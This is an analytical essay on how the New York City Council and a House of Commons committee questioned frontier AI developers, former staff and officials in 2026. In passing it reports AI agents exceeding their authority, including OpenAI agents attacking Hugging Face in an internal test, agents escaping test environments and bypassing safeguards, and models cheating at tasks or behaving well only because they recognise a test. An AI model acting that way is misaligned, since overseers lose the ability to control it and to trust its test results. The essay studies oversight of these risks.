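Because SpaceX gave in, the episode doesn't show whether a court would force a developer to explain its frontier models to a city council. The threat was enough this time, perhaps because a court case would have kept the company's absence in the news. Greg Casar and other House Democrats, who lacked Menin's power to issue a subpoena, had asked unsuccessfully for a similar hearing in Congress.

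### Whom the companies sent

The Council could make a company appear, but the company chose its witnesses. Menin had written to two chief executives by name, and neither testified. All four company witnesses on 5 October appeared by video, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The answers in the table come from KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), ABC Color and Infobae's *Nueva York impulsa controles para la inteligencia artificial tras una audiencia* (2026).

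| Witness | Post | Answer when asked to quantify catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logan Graham, Anthropic | Head of the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities | Anthropic has worked on this for four years and publishes its view of how likely certain threats are |
| Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI | Head of policy development and operations | She didn't know, and didn't think the percentage mattered |
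| Alice Friend, Google | Director of AI and emerging technology policy | The science is not rigorous enough for precise probabilities |
| Shane Cahill, Meta | AI policy director for legislation | He didn't want to be imprecise, and didn't have Meta's framework to hand |

Three of the four worked on policy, which mattered most when members asked about events inside a company. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Dwyer said she wasn't involved in the firings and didn't know whether that was the reason. She knew that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI followed them.

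SpaceXAI's witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, worked in government affairs and had the same difficulty on 16 October. Devin Kim, a former employee, told the committee that only three of the company's 200 technical staff had worked on safety training during his time there. He alleges that SpaceXAI fired him for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. Castillo Madrid testified that she was unaware of his dismissal and allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. A witness who knows little can't make damaging admissions, but also can't rebut damaging claims, so the committee was left with Kim's precise figure even though he was in dispute with the company.

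Menin got further by testing the product herself, showing during the session that Grok would produce a sexualized image of her within seconds. Castillo Madrid could only offer to have the safety team look into it. Members can check a claim this way only if the model is already on sale and the misuse is simple. They could not have tested the unreleased model that attacked Hugging Face this way.

Graham was the only company witness whose job was testing models, and he said the most about measuring risk. But his employer, Anthropic, already publishes risk estimates, so his answer may reflect company policy more than his own expertise. He didn't give a figure for the risk of catastrophe either. The choice of witness therefore explains the gaps in the testimony about dismissals better than it explains the lack of a figure.

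### Asking for a number

Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Dwyer replied that she didn't know and said, "I also don't think it matters whether it's 1% or 10% or 20%". She said that none of those levels was remotely acceptable and that nobody should train a model without an extremely strong case that people could keep it under control. Menin called Dwyer's response "flippant at best" and told the four witnesses that their inability to quantify the risk was "troubling at best".

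Friend was right about precise probabilities. Nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes, and Menin didn't specify what counts as a catastrophe, what period she meant, or whether her question covered one company's models or everyone's. A 1% chance every year adds up to nearly 10% over ten years, so one witness could have said 1% and another 10% without disagreeing.

A witness who can't give a precise probability can still give a rough range or say which risks look largest. Google uses frameworks to detect dangerous capabilities, so its staff must decide when a risk is high enough to act on. If Anthropic publishes estimates of how likely certain threats are, council members could have asked Graham to read them out and then asked the other three witnesses for theirs.

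Dwyer's claim that the percentage doesn't matter is harder to defend. If a 1% chance of catastrophe is unacceptable, then by its own standard OpenAI should train only models it believes carry a lower risk. Members could have asked whether OpenAI believes this about its current models, and on what evidence. Her percentages seem to have referred to AI as a whole, so OpenAI might reply that its own share of the risk is much smaller, but that reply would also depend on how large the risk is.

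The day before the hearing, Politico published Altman's comment that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". When Menin asked about it, Dwyer answered that some risks were clearly unacceptable but that it was important to get the technology to as many people as possible. The two statements are compatible if Altman meant harms well short of catastrophe. But without some indication of the size of the risks they meant, the Council couldn't tell how much risk OpenAI considers acceptable.

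The companies also had a legal reason to avoid estimating the probability of disaster. One of the bills before the Council would let people harmed by foreseeable misuse of an AI system sue a company that lacked reasonable safeguards. A sworn estimate of 5% would help a plaintiff argue that the company had foreseen the disaster.

Even so, the lack of a number looks more like honest uncertainty than evasion. The Council probably lost little, because any number would have been the opinion of a witness with a stake in the matter, which nobody could check and no prosecutor could prove false.

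The companies' answers to narrower questions are better evidence of evasion. Menin asked them to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not selected. Dwyer said OpenAI would not release models it didn't consider safe, which leaves the decision with OpenAI even after a failed test. She also said the company had delayed releases before to strengthen safeguards and would do so again. When asked whether OpenAI would accept legal liability for serious harm, she said it took its responsibility for safety very seriously. According to EPIC, a privacy group whose lawyer also testified, none of the four could confirm that their company had liability insurance for catastrophic risk. Policy staff may well not know whether their company has this insurance, but somebody at each company knows.

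### What the former employees' estimates rest on

Three former employees of AI companies testified before the companies did. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, said that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in human extinction. He gave no figure for the chance of extinction. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said there was a "reasonably high chance" that American companies were building their own adversary: misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, called for more transparency and slower development, and warned that AI companies could gain the kind of power found in authoritarian states. Press accounts do not report him giving a probability.

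Coxon justified his estimate by saying that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system, that AI systems can almost do the research that improves them, and that the companies work like start-ups, releasing things first and fixing them later. He knew that culture first-hand. The intrusions at Hugging Face and in Australia lend some support to his claim about control, since OpenAI's agents did things there that nobody had told them to do.

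These reasons don't justify Coxon's estimate of more than 50%. Someone could accept all of them and still put the chance at 5%, expecting researchers to find better methods of control, or progress to be slower than Coxon thinks. Friend's objection applies to him as much as to the companies, because his experience at Anthropic gives him no more scientific basis for the forecast than she has. In his favour, he didn't claim much precision, since "more likely than not" covers everything from just over half to near certainty. Former employees can have interests of their own, but Coxon's resignation suggests that he means what he says. The Council could treat his estimate as good evidence of how worried one informed person is, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is.

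The companies declined to offer even a range, which left Coxon's estimate unopposed, and it then dominated the coverage. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) and *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) both quoted him in their headlines and reported that the companies couldn't say how big the risk was.

Developers were not the main witnesses in New York. They supplied four witnesses in a schedule of 14 panels with dozens of speakers, and they spoke after critics who had worked in the same industry. But those critics also shaped the agenda. EPIC wanted the Council to address harms that AI is already causing New Yorkers, but its lawyer began speaking almost nine hours into the recording, after members had heard both the companies and their former staff discuss catastrophic risks.

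### Self-regulation and the ten bills

Dwyer acknowledged under oath that voluntary commitments and self-regulation are not enough to make AI safe, and said OpenAI supports regulation of frontier models. Less than a week earlier, President Trump had signed an agreement on voluntary steps that largely lets the companies regulate themselves. Graham welcomed "smart regulation" and saw a role for state and local government, according to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*. Friend asked for a comprehensive federal framework, which would leave less for a city to do. The witnesses were open to some of the Council's ideas, but agreeing that self-regulation is insufficient doesn't commit a company to supporting any particular bill.

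The Council was considering ten bills. The most ambitious would ban the sale or deployment of certain models in the city unless a third party had validated them and a human operator could shut them down. Each violation could bring a penalty of up to $25,000, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Other bills would:

- protect employees and some contractors who report dangerous conduct involving AI;
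- give people whose complaints lead to enforcement 25% of the money the city recovers;
- require disclosure of certain safety incidents, in some cases within 24 hours for city agencies;
- prohibit unauthorized AI depictions of public officials.

None of the ten had become law when BKReader reported on the follow-up hearing on 20 October, and there is no clear record of a later vote on the package. The technology committee planned to write to the companies again and propose more legislation.

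### What a city can do about a frontier model

New York City has regulated AI before, but on a smaller scale. *Artificially Inevitable* (New York City Public Advocate, 2026) describes a 2021 law on automated tools that employers use in hiring, and the New York City Council (2025) announced a package on city agencies' use of AI. These employers and agencies are in the city, where officials can inspect what they do.

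A developer can train a frontier model in another state, and an accident there could affect New York even if no one sells the model in the city. Even state governors concede that Congress and the federal government can do more than they can, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Penalties of $25,000 would have little effect on a large developer unless the city counted each sale as a separate violation. The city would also need staff who could tell a thorough validation from a superficial one.

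Coxon told the Council that shutdown switches might help in the short term, but that long-term safety required a slowdown in frontier development, which no city can impose. Menin answered such doubts by saying that New York's laws would be the first of their kind and might push the federal government and other places to act.

The Council has been more willing to act on harms that occur in local shops and on local customers' phones. Common Dreams reported in *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* that the Council voted 44 to 5 to ban surveillance pricing, in which businesses use personal data to charge people different prices for the same product. The city's consumer protection department can investigate complaints under that law by comparing what two customers paid.

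## The House of Commons hearing of October 2026

In 2025 Google and OpenAI declined to attend a House of Commons session on AI and copyright. On 13 October 2026 they sent witnesses to another Commons committee, as did Anthropic and Meta. All four companies had testified in New York eight days earlier, after former employees had spoken. In London MPs added a third group, the government's own testers and officials, who spoke last and could comment on the companies' testimony.

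### Invitations and questions

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, has 11 members: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. On 22 September it wrote to the four companies inviting them to appear (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026), though LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that MPs had "summoned" them. The committee gave the companies a week to say whether they would come and asked them to answer its questions in writing beforehand.

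Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reports that there were ten questions. They covered compulsory safety testing, the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release, and access to models and training data for the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. The examples the committee published also included the question of what stops competition from producing "a race to the bottom in safety".

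These were mostly questions about what the law should require. None of the published examples was about what had happened in a particular incident, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face only three months before. The companies sent policy staff, who can answer questions about the law well.

The Commons had no more power to make the companies attend in 2026 than in 2025. But staying away probably looked worse by then, because AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly backed tougher safeguards.

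AISI was harder to schedule than the companies. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to the institute's director, Byrne (2026) complained that a request to meet in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months, and that AISI had then offered a date when MPs would be away. Byrne called AISI to give evidence on 13 October, and wrote to the companies a week later.

### Former employees go first

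The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) gives the schedule, with an hour for each panel.

| Start | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2pm | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Aengus Lynch (AI researcher), Steven Adler (Guidelight AI Standards), Geoffrey Irving (Resolution) |
| 3pm | Lord Booth-Smith (Anthropic), Tom Duff Gordon (OpenAI), Owen Larter (Google DeepMind), Rob Sherman (Meta) |
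| 4pm | Henry de Zoete (AISI), Cat Little (Cabinet Office), Alexandra Jones (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade) |

Developers had four of the 11 witness seats and a third of the time, or about 15 minutes for each company, including questions.

The schedule listed the first panel's current jobs but not their former ones, which were the main reason for calling them. Kokotajlo and Adler had been researchers at OpenAI. The committee described the panel as former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, so Lynch, Irving or both must have worked at Anthropic. According to Koopman (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, the committee had also invited Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September. He was not among the witnesses.

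Their current jobs matter too. Adler had co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, and an organization that works on standards might benefit from a law requiring companies to meet them. MPs would have had to raise this possible conflict of interest themselves.

Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry was building increasingly powerful models without knowing how to control them, and that its tolerance for risk was "catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). MPs could do little with this judgement except decide how far to trust him. His account of working at OpenAI was more useful. He said he had felt pressure to "mince my words" in public, and that the company had stopped the publication of some internal research and forecasts. A committee that can send for papers could ask OpenAI for that research by name.

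Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling its technology "dangerous", and acknowledged that the culture might have changed since he left in late 2024. This admission makes him more believable, but it also shows how quickly a former employee's knowledge can go out of date. Neither he nor Kokotajlo was at OpenAI when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so they could not say from experience how its managers had handled the warnings.

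One of the former OpenAI researchers also told MPs that an Anthropic employee had considered a 5% chance of AI plotting against humanity. This was second-hand evidence about the private opinion of someone at a different company. It would have been worth very little on its own, but Anthropic's witness was about to testify and could be asked about it.

### What the companies said in reply

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said it "immediately put" the first panel's evidence to the companies (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). On three subjects, the companies' answers can be compared with what the former employees had said or implied.

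Kokotajlo had accused the industry of taking reckless risks. Duff Gordon, who runs OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, replied that OpenAI was not "racing to the bottom", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. The phrase closely follows the question that the committee had published three weeks earlier, so he had time to prepare his answer. As evidence, he cited OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. "We found it didn't refuse enough," he said, adding that the model had not progressed enough on alignment.

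OpenAI's example of GPT-6.1 Astra deserves some weight, because cancelling a planned release costs money and anyone can see that the model did not come out. Duff Gordon was also admitting that OpenAI had trained a model it considered unsafe, which is unflattering. But OpenAI chose the example, and one cancelled release shows only that a bad result can stop a model. It does not show how bad the result has to be, or whether OpenAI released earlier models with milder versions of the same fault. The former employees could not answer these questions, because Adler had left almost two years before. MPs would have learned more by asking for Astra's test results alongside those of the last model OpenAI released.

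Kokotajlo had also said that companies don't know how to control what they are building. Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords, holds the same post at Anthropic as Duff Gordon does at OpenAI. He called Anthropic's safety processes "rigorous" and said, "For our deployed models, we think they are safe". "Deployed" excludes models that are still in training or that only Anthropic's staff can use. Kokotajlo's warning was largely about such models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

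Booth-Smith also told MPs more than he needed to. He said that Anthropic was still learning how people used its models, that its Mythos model had been finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month, and that AI might do real harm by helping people make biological or chemical weapons. The Mythos figure is a poor example of testimony against interest, because it is also good publicity for the product. The warning about weapons had support from outside the industry. On the same day Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, said in his annual speech on threats that this was the misuse of AI that concerned him most, although it had not happened yet.

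MPs got something close to a commitment on a third subject, what a company would do about a dangerous model. Duff Gordon said that if AISI or the intelligence agencies raised the alarm about a model, OpenAI would investigate at once as a top priority and could halt its training or release. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw a model if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Under both answers, the developer still decides whether the evidence is good enough. Both men added that they can't always switch a model off, because other companies may be running it on their own computers. This admission is useful because a minister might easily assume that developers can always do so.

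Because the critics testified first, the companies had to answer specific complaints on the record within an hour of hearing them, rather than just present their safety policies. The weakness of this order was that the former employees had no second turn, so nobody who had worked at OpenAI was left at the table to say whether Duff Gordon's example was typical. Economic theory suggests that much of the benefit of hearing opposed witnesses comes from the chance to rebut. The committee could easily have provided that chance by keeping ten minutes at the end for the first panel to return.

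### The split over binding rules

The companies disagreed most clearly about whether safety rules should be compulsory. Infobae gives the fullest account of their answers.

| Company | Position on 13 October |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The rules should be mandatory, because voluntary commitments are not enough |
| OpenAI | Some parts should be mandatory, starting with incident reporting, and there should be an international convention |
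| Google DeepMind | The priority is to work on standards |
| Meta | Britain is not starting from a blank page, because it already has regulators for particular sectors |

Infobae describes Google DeepMind and Meta as refusing to support a binding framework, but their reported answers were vaguer. Asked directly, Larter talked instead about standards, which can be voluntary or compulsory. Sherman praised what Britain already had. Neither seems to have said that he opposed a new law, and it would have taken a follow-up question to make them say whether they supported one.

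Little of this was new. A week earlier, OpenAI's witness in New York had said self-regulation was not enough. In February, Sherman had told another parliamentary committee that the UK's strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. But the hearing put the four positions side by side in public, which Schumer's summary of the first Insight Forum had not done.

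Commercial interests could explain some of the split. Meta has often released models that anyone can download, so a law restricting such releases would burden it far more than Anthropic. Duff Gordon preferred to start with incident reporting, which would commit OpenAI to much less than a rule allowing a regulator to block its next model.

The four companies disagreed about policy but hardly at all about facts. No developer told MPs that a rival's model was unsafe or that a rival had misreported a test, and none would have had the records to prove it. Their policy disagreements therefore give a committee a good idea of who would support or resist a bill, but very little evidence of how dangerous the models are.

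### What the officials admitted

Before the officials spoke, two companies had told MPs what they would do if AISI warned them about a model. De Zoete, AISI's director, explained that AISI cannot stop a company that ignores such a warning from releasing the model, even if AISI considers it dangerous. AISI does not certify, approve or reject models, and it can test only what companies choose to hand over. Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which AISI is part of, agreed that the whole system is voluntary for now.

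Parliament already knew this in outline. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported that in September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had found that developers deal with AISI voluntarily and that regulators can't prevent a release. But LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI* reported that in the same month Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, had insisted that people should have confidence in the UK's safeguards. After 13 October a minister would have found it harder to offer that reassurance, because the officials in charge had publicly described the safeguards' limits.

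The officials' evidence was also the most reliable of the day, because whether AISI has a legal power is a matter of fact and the admission didn't help the government's reputation. AISI is a less certain check on the companies themselves, because it needs their goodwill to get the next model. De Zoete therefore had a reason to avoid embarrassing any of them by name. He could have told MPs which developers had handed over models late or refused access, which would have tested the voluntary system much better than asking the companies whether they liked it. Press accounts don't mention him doing so.

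### From the testimony to ten gaps

The committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The table lists each gap beside the closest testimony from the 13 October hearing that the press reported.

| Gap | Closest testimony |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | Kokotajlo: the industry tolerates far too much risk |
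| No legal power to obtain access to models | Officials: AISI depends on voluntary access |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Companies: they would not release unsafe models |
| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | Kokotajlo: companies don't know how to control what they are building |
| No compulsory safety assessment before release | De Zoete: AISI does not certify models |
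| No compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses | Duff Gordon: reporting should be mandatory |
| No power to stop unsafe development or release | De Zoete: AISI can't block a release |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Duff Gordon: OpenAI doesn't always control models that others run |
| Unclear liability and poor routes to redress | None reported |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Kokotajlo: pressure to soften his public statements |

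Such a match doesn't prove that the committee relied on the witness. The report summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, strengthens the evidence for some of the links. The finding on whistleblowers rests most clearly on the first panel, because former employees had described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. Current employees were unlikely to volunteer this, and AISI would not have known it.

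The developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. In its finding on verification, the committee acknowledged this assurance but concluded from the developers' own evidence that each company applies a different threshold and decides for itself whether its model has met it. If only one developer had testified, MPs might have mistaken its threshold for the industry's standard. Calling four developers revealed the differences, even though their interests were broadly similar.

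Other findings depended less on the hearing. The report's summary describes AI agents escaping from test environments, getting into government systems and bypassing safeguards, all of which was public before the hearing. The committee had asked the companies about compulsory incident reporting in September, so that idea did not come from OpenAI. The committee also used OECD productivity estimates, rather than developers' evidence, to calculate its main economic figure, which was that AI could leave the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years.

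The committee recommended an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator would be able to demand independent verification, pause risky training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, with technical evidence from AISI. Developers would have to support their safety claims with evidence and give evaluators proper access. Developers were therefore not the main voice in the report, though they supplied more than a third of the witnesses. The committee used their account of their own policies mainly as a reason not to rely on those policies.

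### Whether the hearing was a fair test

Byrne had formed a view on self-regulation before any witness spoke. In mid-September he told Koopman that "voluntary self-regulation is unlikely to be a sustainable safeguard for the future". In his letter to the companies, he argued that recent warnings had shown British policy was "not yet fit for the future". He later told *Wired*, in remarks that Infobae quoted, that the session was meant to expose how widely the companies differed and to show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation.

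A fair test needs a possible result that would count against the theory, and it is hard to think of one here. The companies split, and the next day Byrne spoke of "disarray among the tech giants". If all four had asked for binding rules, he could have said that even the industry had given up on self-regulation, and if all four had opposed them, that they were protecting themselves. "Disarray" is also a strong word when two companies favoured some compulsory rules and the other two avoided the question.

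The disagreement doesn't support his conclusion in any case, because companies can differ about legislation and still keep every voluntary promise. To find out whether self-regulation works, the committee would have had to list those promises and check whether the companies handed over each model before release, how quickly they reported incidents, and whether they changed anything after AISI found a problem. De Zoete could have supplied some of that evidence, and the companies could have disputed it.

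The choice of witnesses also favoured critics, who made up the entire first panel. No independent academic testified, and neither did anyone from outside the companies who thought existing regulators could cope. That left Google DeepMind and Meta to defend the voluntary approach, and their support for it was easy to dismiss.

Still, the companies were treated more fairly than a prosecutor usually treats a suspect. They saw the questions three weeks ahead, could answer in writing, and heard the accusations before they had to respond. The most important finding was that no British authority can block a dangerous release, which would have been just as true under a friendlier chair. Byrne was also open about his purpose, so readers can discount his conclusions accordingly. Ted Cruz's 2025 hearing had an equally definite purpose, and he called no critics.

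On 14 October the committee announced that the hearing had opened a long-term inquiry, which gives it a chance to do better. It said it would track commitments, return to unanswered questions and test the accounts of government and industry against independent evidence. If it does, Duff Gordon or his successor may have to explain what OpenAI did the next time AISI raised a concern.

### The government's next steps

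The government's reply to the report is due by about 18 January 2027. Neither ministers nor the four companies appear to have published a response by early December.

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, did discuss the subject on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the select committees. He said AI was at a "tipping point" where it could begin to cause significant harm. He wanted countries to agree on four aims, as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported:

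- people should stay in control of AI and be able to tell it when it has gone wrong;
- developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks;
- the public should benefit, and bad actors should not get hold of the technology.

Burnham's second and third aims overlap with the committee's report. The main difference is how he planned to achieve them. He hoped for a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in November 2027, and in the meantime he asked companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help in evaluating their models, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. That leaves the voluntary system in place for at least another year. The committee had warned against letting the search for an international agreement delay protection at home.

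Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. His evidence for acting came largely from AISI. He read MPs parts of a letter from the institute, which said it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Two days earlier, he had spoken privately to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of progress. MPs could question him on the letter, but they had no record of what Amodei and Hassabis had told him.

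## Choosing the other witnesses and testing what a developer says

Developers can fairly object to playing a smaller part in hearings because the other witnesses have interests too, and most of them know less about the model. The critics who testified in New York and London included people who run organizations, publish forecasts or work on standards that a new law might require. Since inviting someone else isn't enough to get a disinterested account of a model, a committee can choose witnesses whose interests conflict and who know different things, and check the most important facts against documents.

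### Academics and their funding

An academic who studies how to test AI models can explain what a good safety score leaves out, such as whether the model behaved well only because it recognized the test. The developer may know this too but has little reason to mention it. Legislators need this help because, as Yew and Judge argue in work cited by Tran and colleagues, technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

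Many academics depend on the companies that develop AI. Tran and colleagues cite research arguing that AI companies fund university work, sponsor academic events and control much of the data and computing power that researchers use. A professor who studies the largest models may need free computing time or early access from a developer, and could lose either by criticizing that developer too harshly in testimony.

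A committee that accepted only peer-reviewed research would miss much of the recent work. In the comments on AI rules that Tran and colleagues examined, 42% of the research citations were to preprints, and fewer than half of those preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed publication. The committee would do better to ask who paid for a study and who supplied the model.

### Former employees

Former employees can say which results worried the staff, who objected to a release and whether managers listened. But their knowledge quickly goes out of date. For example, Steven Adler had left OpenAI well before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

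There were better-informed witnesses. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). None of the three was on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's witness list for 13 October.

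The three would not have been neutral witnesses. They allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, while OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. A committee could discount their view of OpenAI's motives and still learn a lot from them about what the investigation found.

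Money can also keep former staff quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back shares that former staff had already earned. But former staff who still hold shares have a reason to protect the company. Kokotajlo has a different stake, because he has published detailed forecasts of rapid AI progress and would lose some credibility if they turned out badly wrong.

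### Safety and civil-liberties groups

Campaign groups can gather complaints from many people and raise subjects that no company wants to discuss. But these groups rarely know much about an unreleased model, and they often have a proposal to defend. The British group ControlAI, for example, drafted a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). Private member's bills like this one seldom become law without government support.

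Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for a broader AI law the same month. An MP can properly sponsor a bill he agrees with. But if ControlAI testified about superintelligence, it would be promoting its own draft, and members should know that.

The groups' donors may have financial interests in AI developers. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest donors to AI safety work, both invested in Anthropic in 2021. A group they support might sincerely favour a rule that also suits Anthropic. The overlap could reflect the donors' worries about AI, but a committee can't judge whether it does unless it knows about the investments.

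Advocacy groups also bargain over legislation, so one critic on a panel can't speak for all of them. In October 2025 some commentators urged safety advocates to leave their wider coalition and accept limits on state AI laws in return for federal rules on frontier models. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* opposed the idea, partly because it would alienate groups concerned with child safety and labour. A safety group's testimony may therefore be a poor guide to what a civil-liberties group or a union would accept.

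### Outside evaluators and rival companies

An evaluator such as METR can run the same tests on several companies' models, so it can tell members whether one developer's results are unusual. But it needs the companies' permission to test again. KJZZ reported that Balesni feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators. Even if Balesni was wrong, an evaluator without a legal right of access has to consider how its testimony will affect whether a developer lets it back in.

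Rival companies don't have each other's records, but they know what safeguards cost and whether they are feasible. In January 2026 James Drayson, chief executive of the British chatbot company Locai Labs, was due to testify to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He accused Silicon Valley companies of "pretending the problem doesn't exist" over AI-generated explicit images, and said that no company could guarantee its models wouldn't produce them, according to Tech.eu's *No AI can promise to be safe* (2026). Locai banned users under 18 and delayed risky features.

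His criticism of larger competitors was also good advertising for Locai. His testimony was useful as evidence that a company can ban children and hold back features, and members could ask him how many customers Locai lost by doing so. According to the UK Parliament's transcript of that session, the committee carefully introduced its private-sector witnesses as organizations "which say they are working" to make AI safe.

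### Government institutes

Government testers can compare companies too, and they have no product to sell. AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its published research on how models cheat at tasks suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models improve.

Governments also hear from victims. LBC reported that Andy Burnham told MPs Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. A developer can look for misuse of its own service, but it can't count attacks across the country, especially ones that use another company's model.

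AISI's access has been patchy, however. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, and asked the next government to identify any companies that had refused.

Officials can have conflicts of interest as well. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Testers who hope to eventually work for a developer have a milder form of the same conflict.

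A regulator may also be judging its own work. Britain's data protection regulator told the human rights committee that the privacy problems AI raises were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. But the committee concluded that existing law was not fit for purpose.

### People affected by AI, and the case for leaving it to experts

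People without technical training can describe what happened after someone read a model's answers. In September 2025 Matthew Raine told a Senate subcommittee about his 16-year-old son's conversations with ChatGPT in the months before the boy took his own life. Although the company had records of the conversations, only the family could describe what was happening at home.

Affected people can also tell legislators whether complaints procedures work. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, describe an example from the Joint Committee on Human Rights' report in which AI monitoring of a workplace led to unsubstantiated disciplinary action. The committee found that people often don't know AI is being used in ways that affect them, so a developer's count of complaints will miss many of those affected. The committee also thought the risks were particularly acute for minority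 groups (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*).

There is also a democratic argument that expertise can help someone estimate a risk but gives them no special right to decide whether others should bear it.

The argument for hearing only from experts is strongest when members have a narrow technical question, such as whether a model can escape a test environment. A bereaved parent can't answer that, and hearing from one leaves less time for the test records. One death also doesn't show how common such deaths are. Members may be reluctant to challenge a grieving witness, so mistakes can go uncorrected, and a campaign group may have chosen the witness for emotional effect. If the model is unreleased, it may not have harmed anyone yet.

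These are good reasons to keep affected people off a panel about test results, but not to exclude them from the inquiry. Experts also make a value judgement when they decide which risks to discuss. For an unreleased model, the most useful non-specialists may be the people who would have to deal with a failure, such as hospital IT staff.

### Fuller disclosure of interests

Existing disclosure rules mostly miss private money. A committee could close much of the gap by asking every witness to list, for the past 36 months:

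- pay, grants, computing credits and free model access from any developer;
- shares or options in a developer, including those held by the witness's main donors where the witness knows of them;
- agreements that limit what the witness may say or publish;
- bills, standards or products that the witness helped to create and that the hearing might affect.

Leading medical journals already ask their authors about grants, fees and shares over the same period. A disclosure can be short. Dugan ended his *Wall Street Journal* report on the New York hearing by noting that the paper's owner has a licensing partnership with OpenAI and a commercial agreement with Google, so readers could decide whether that mattered.

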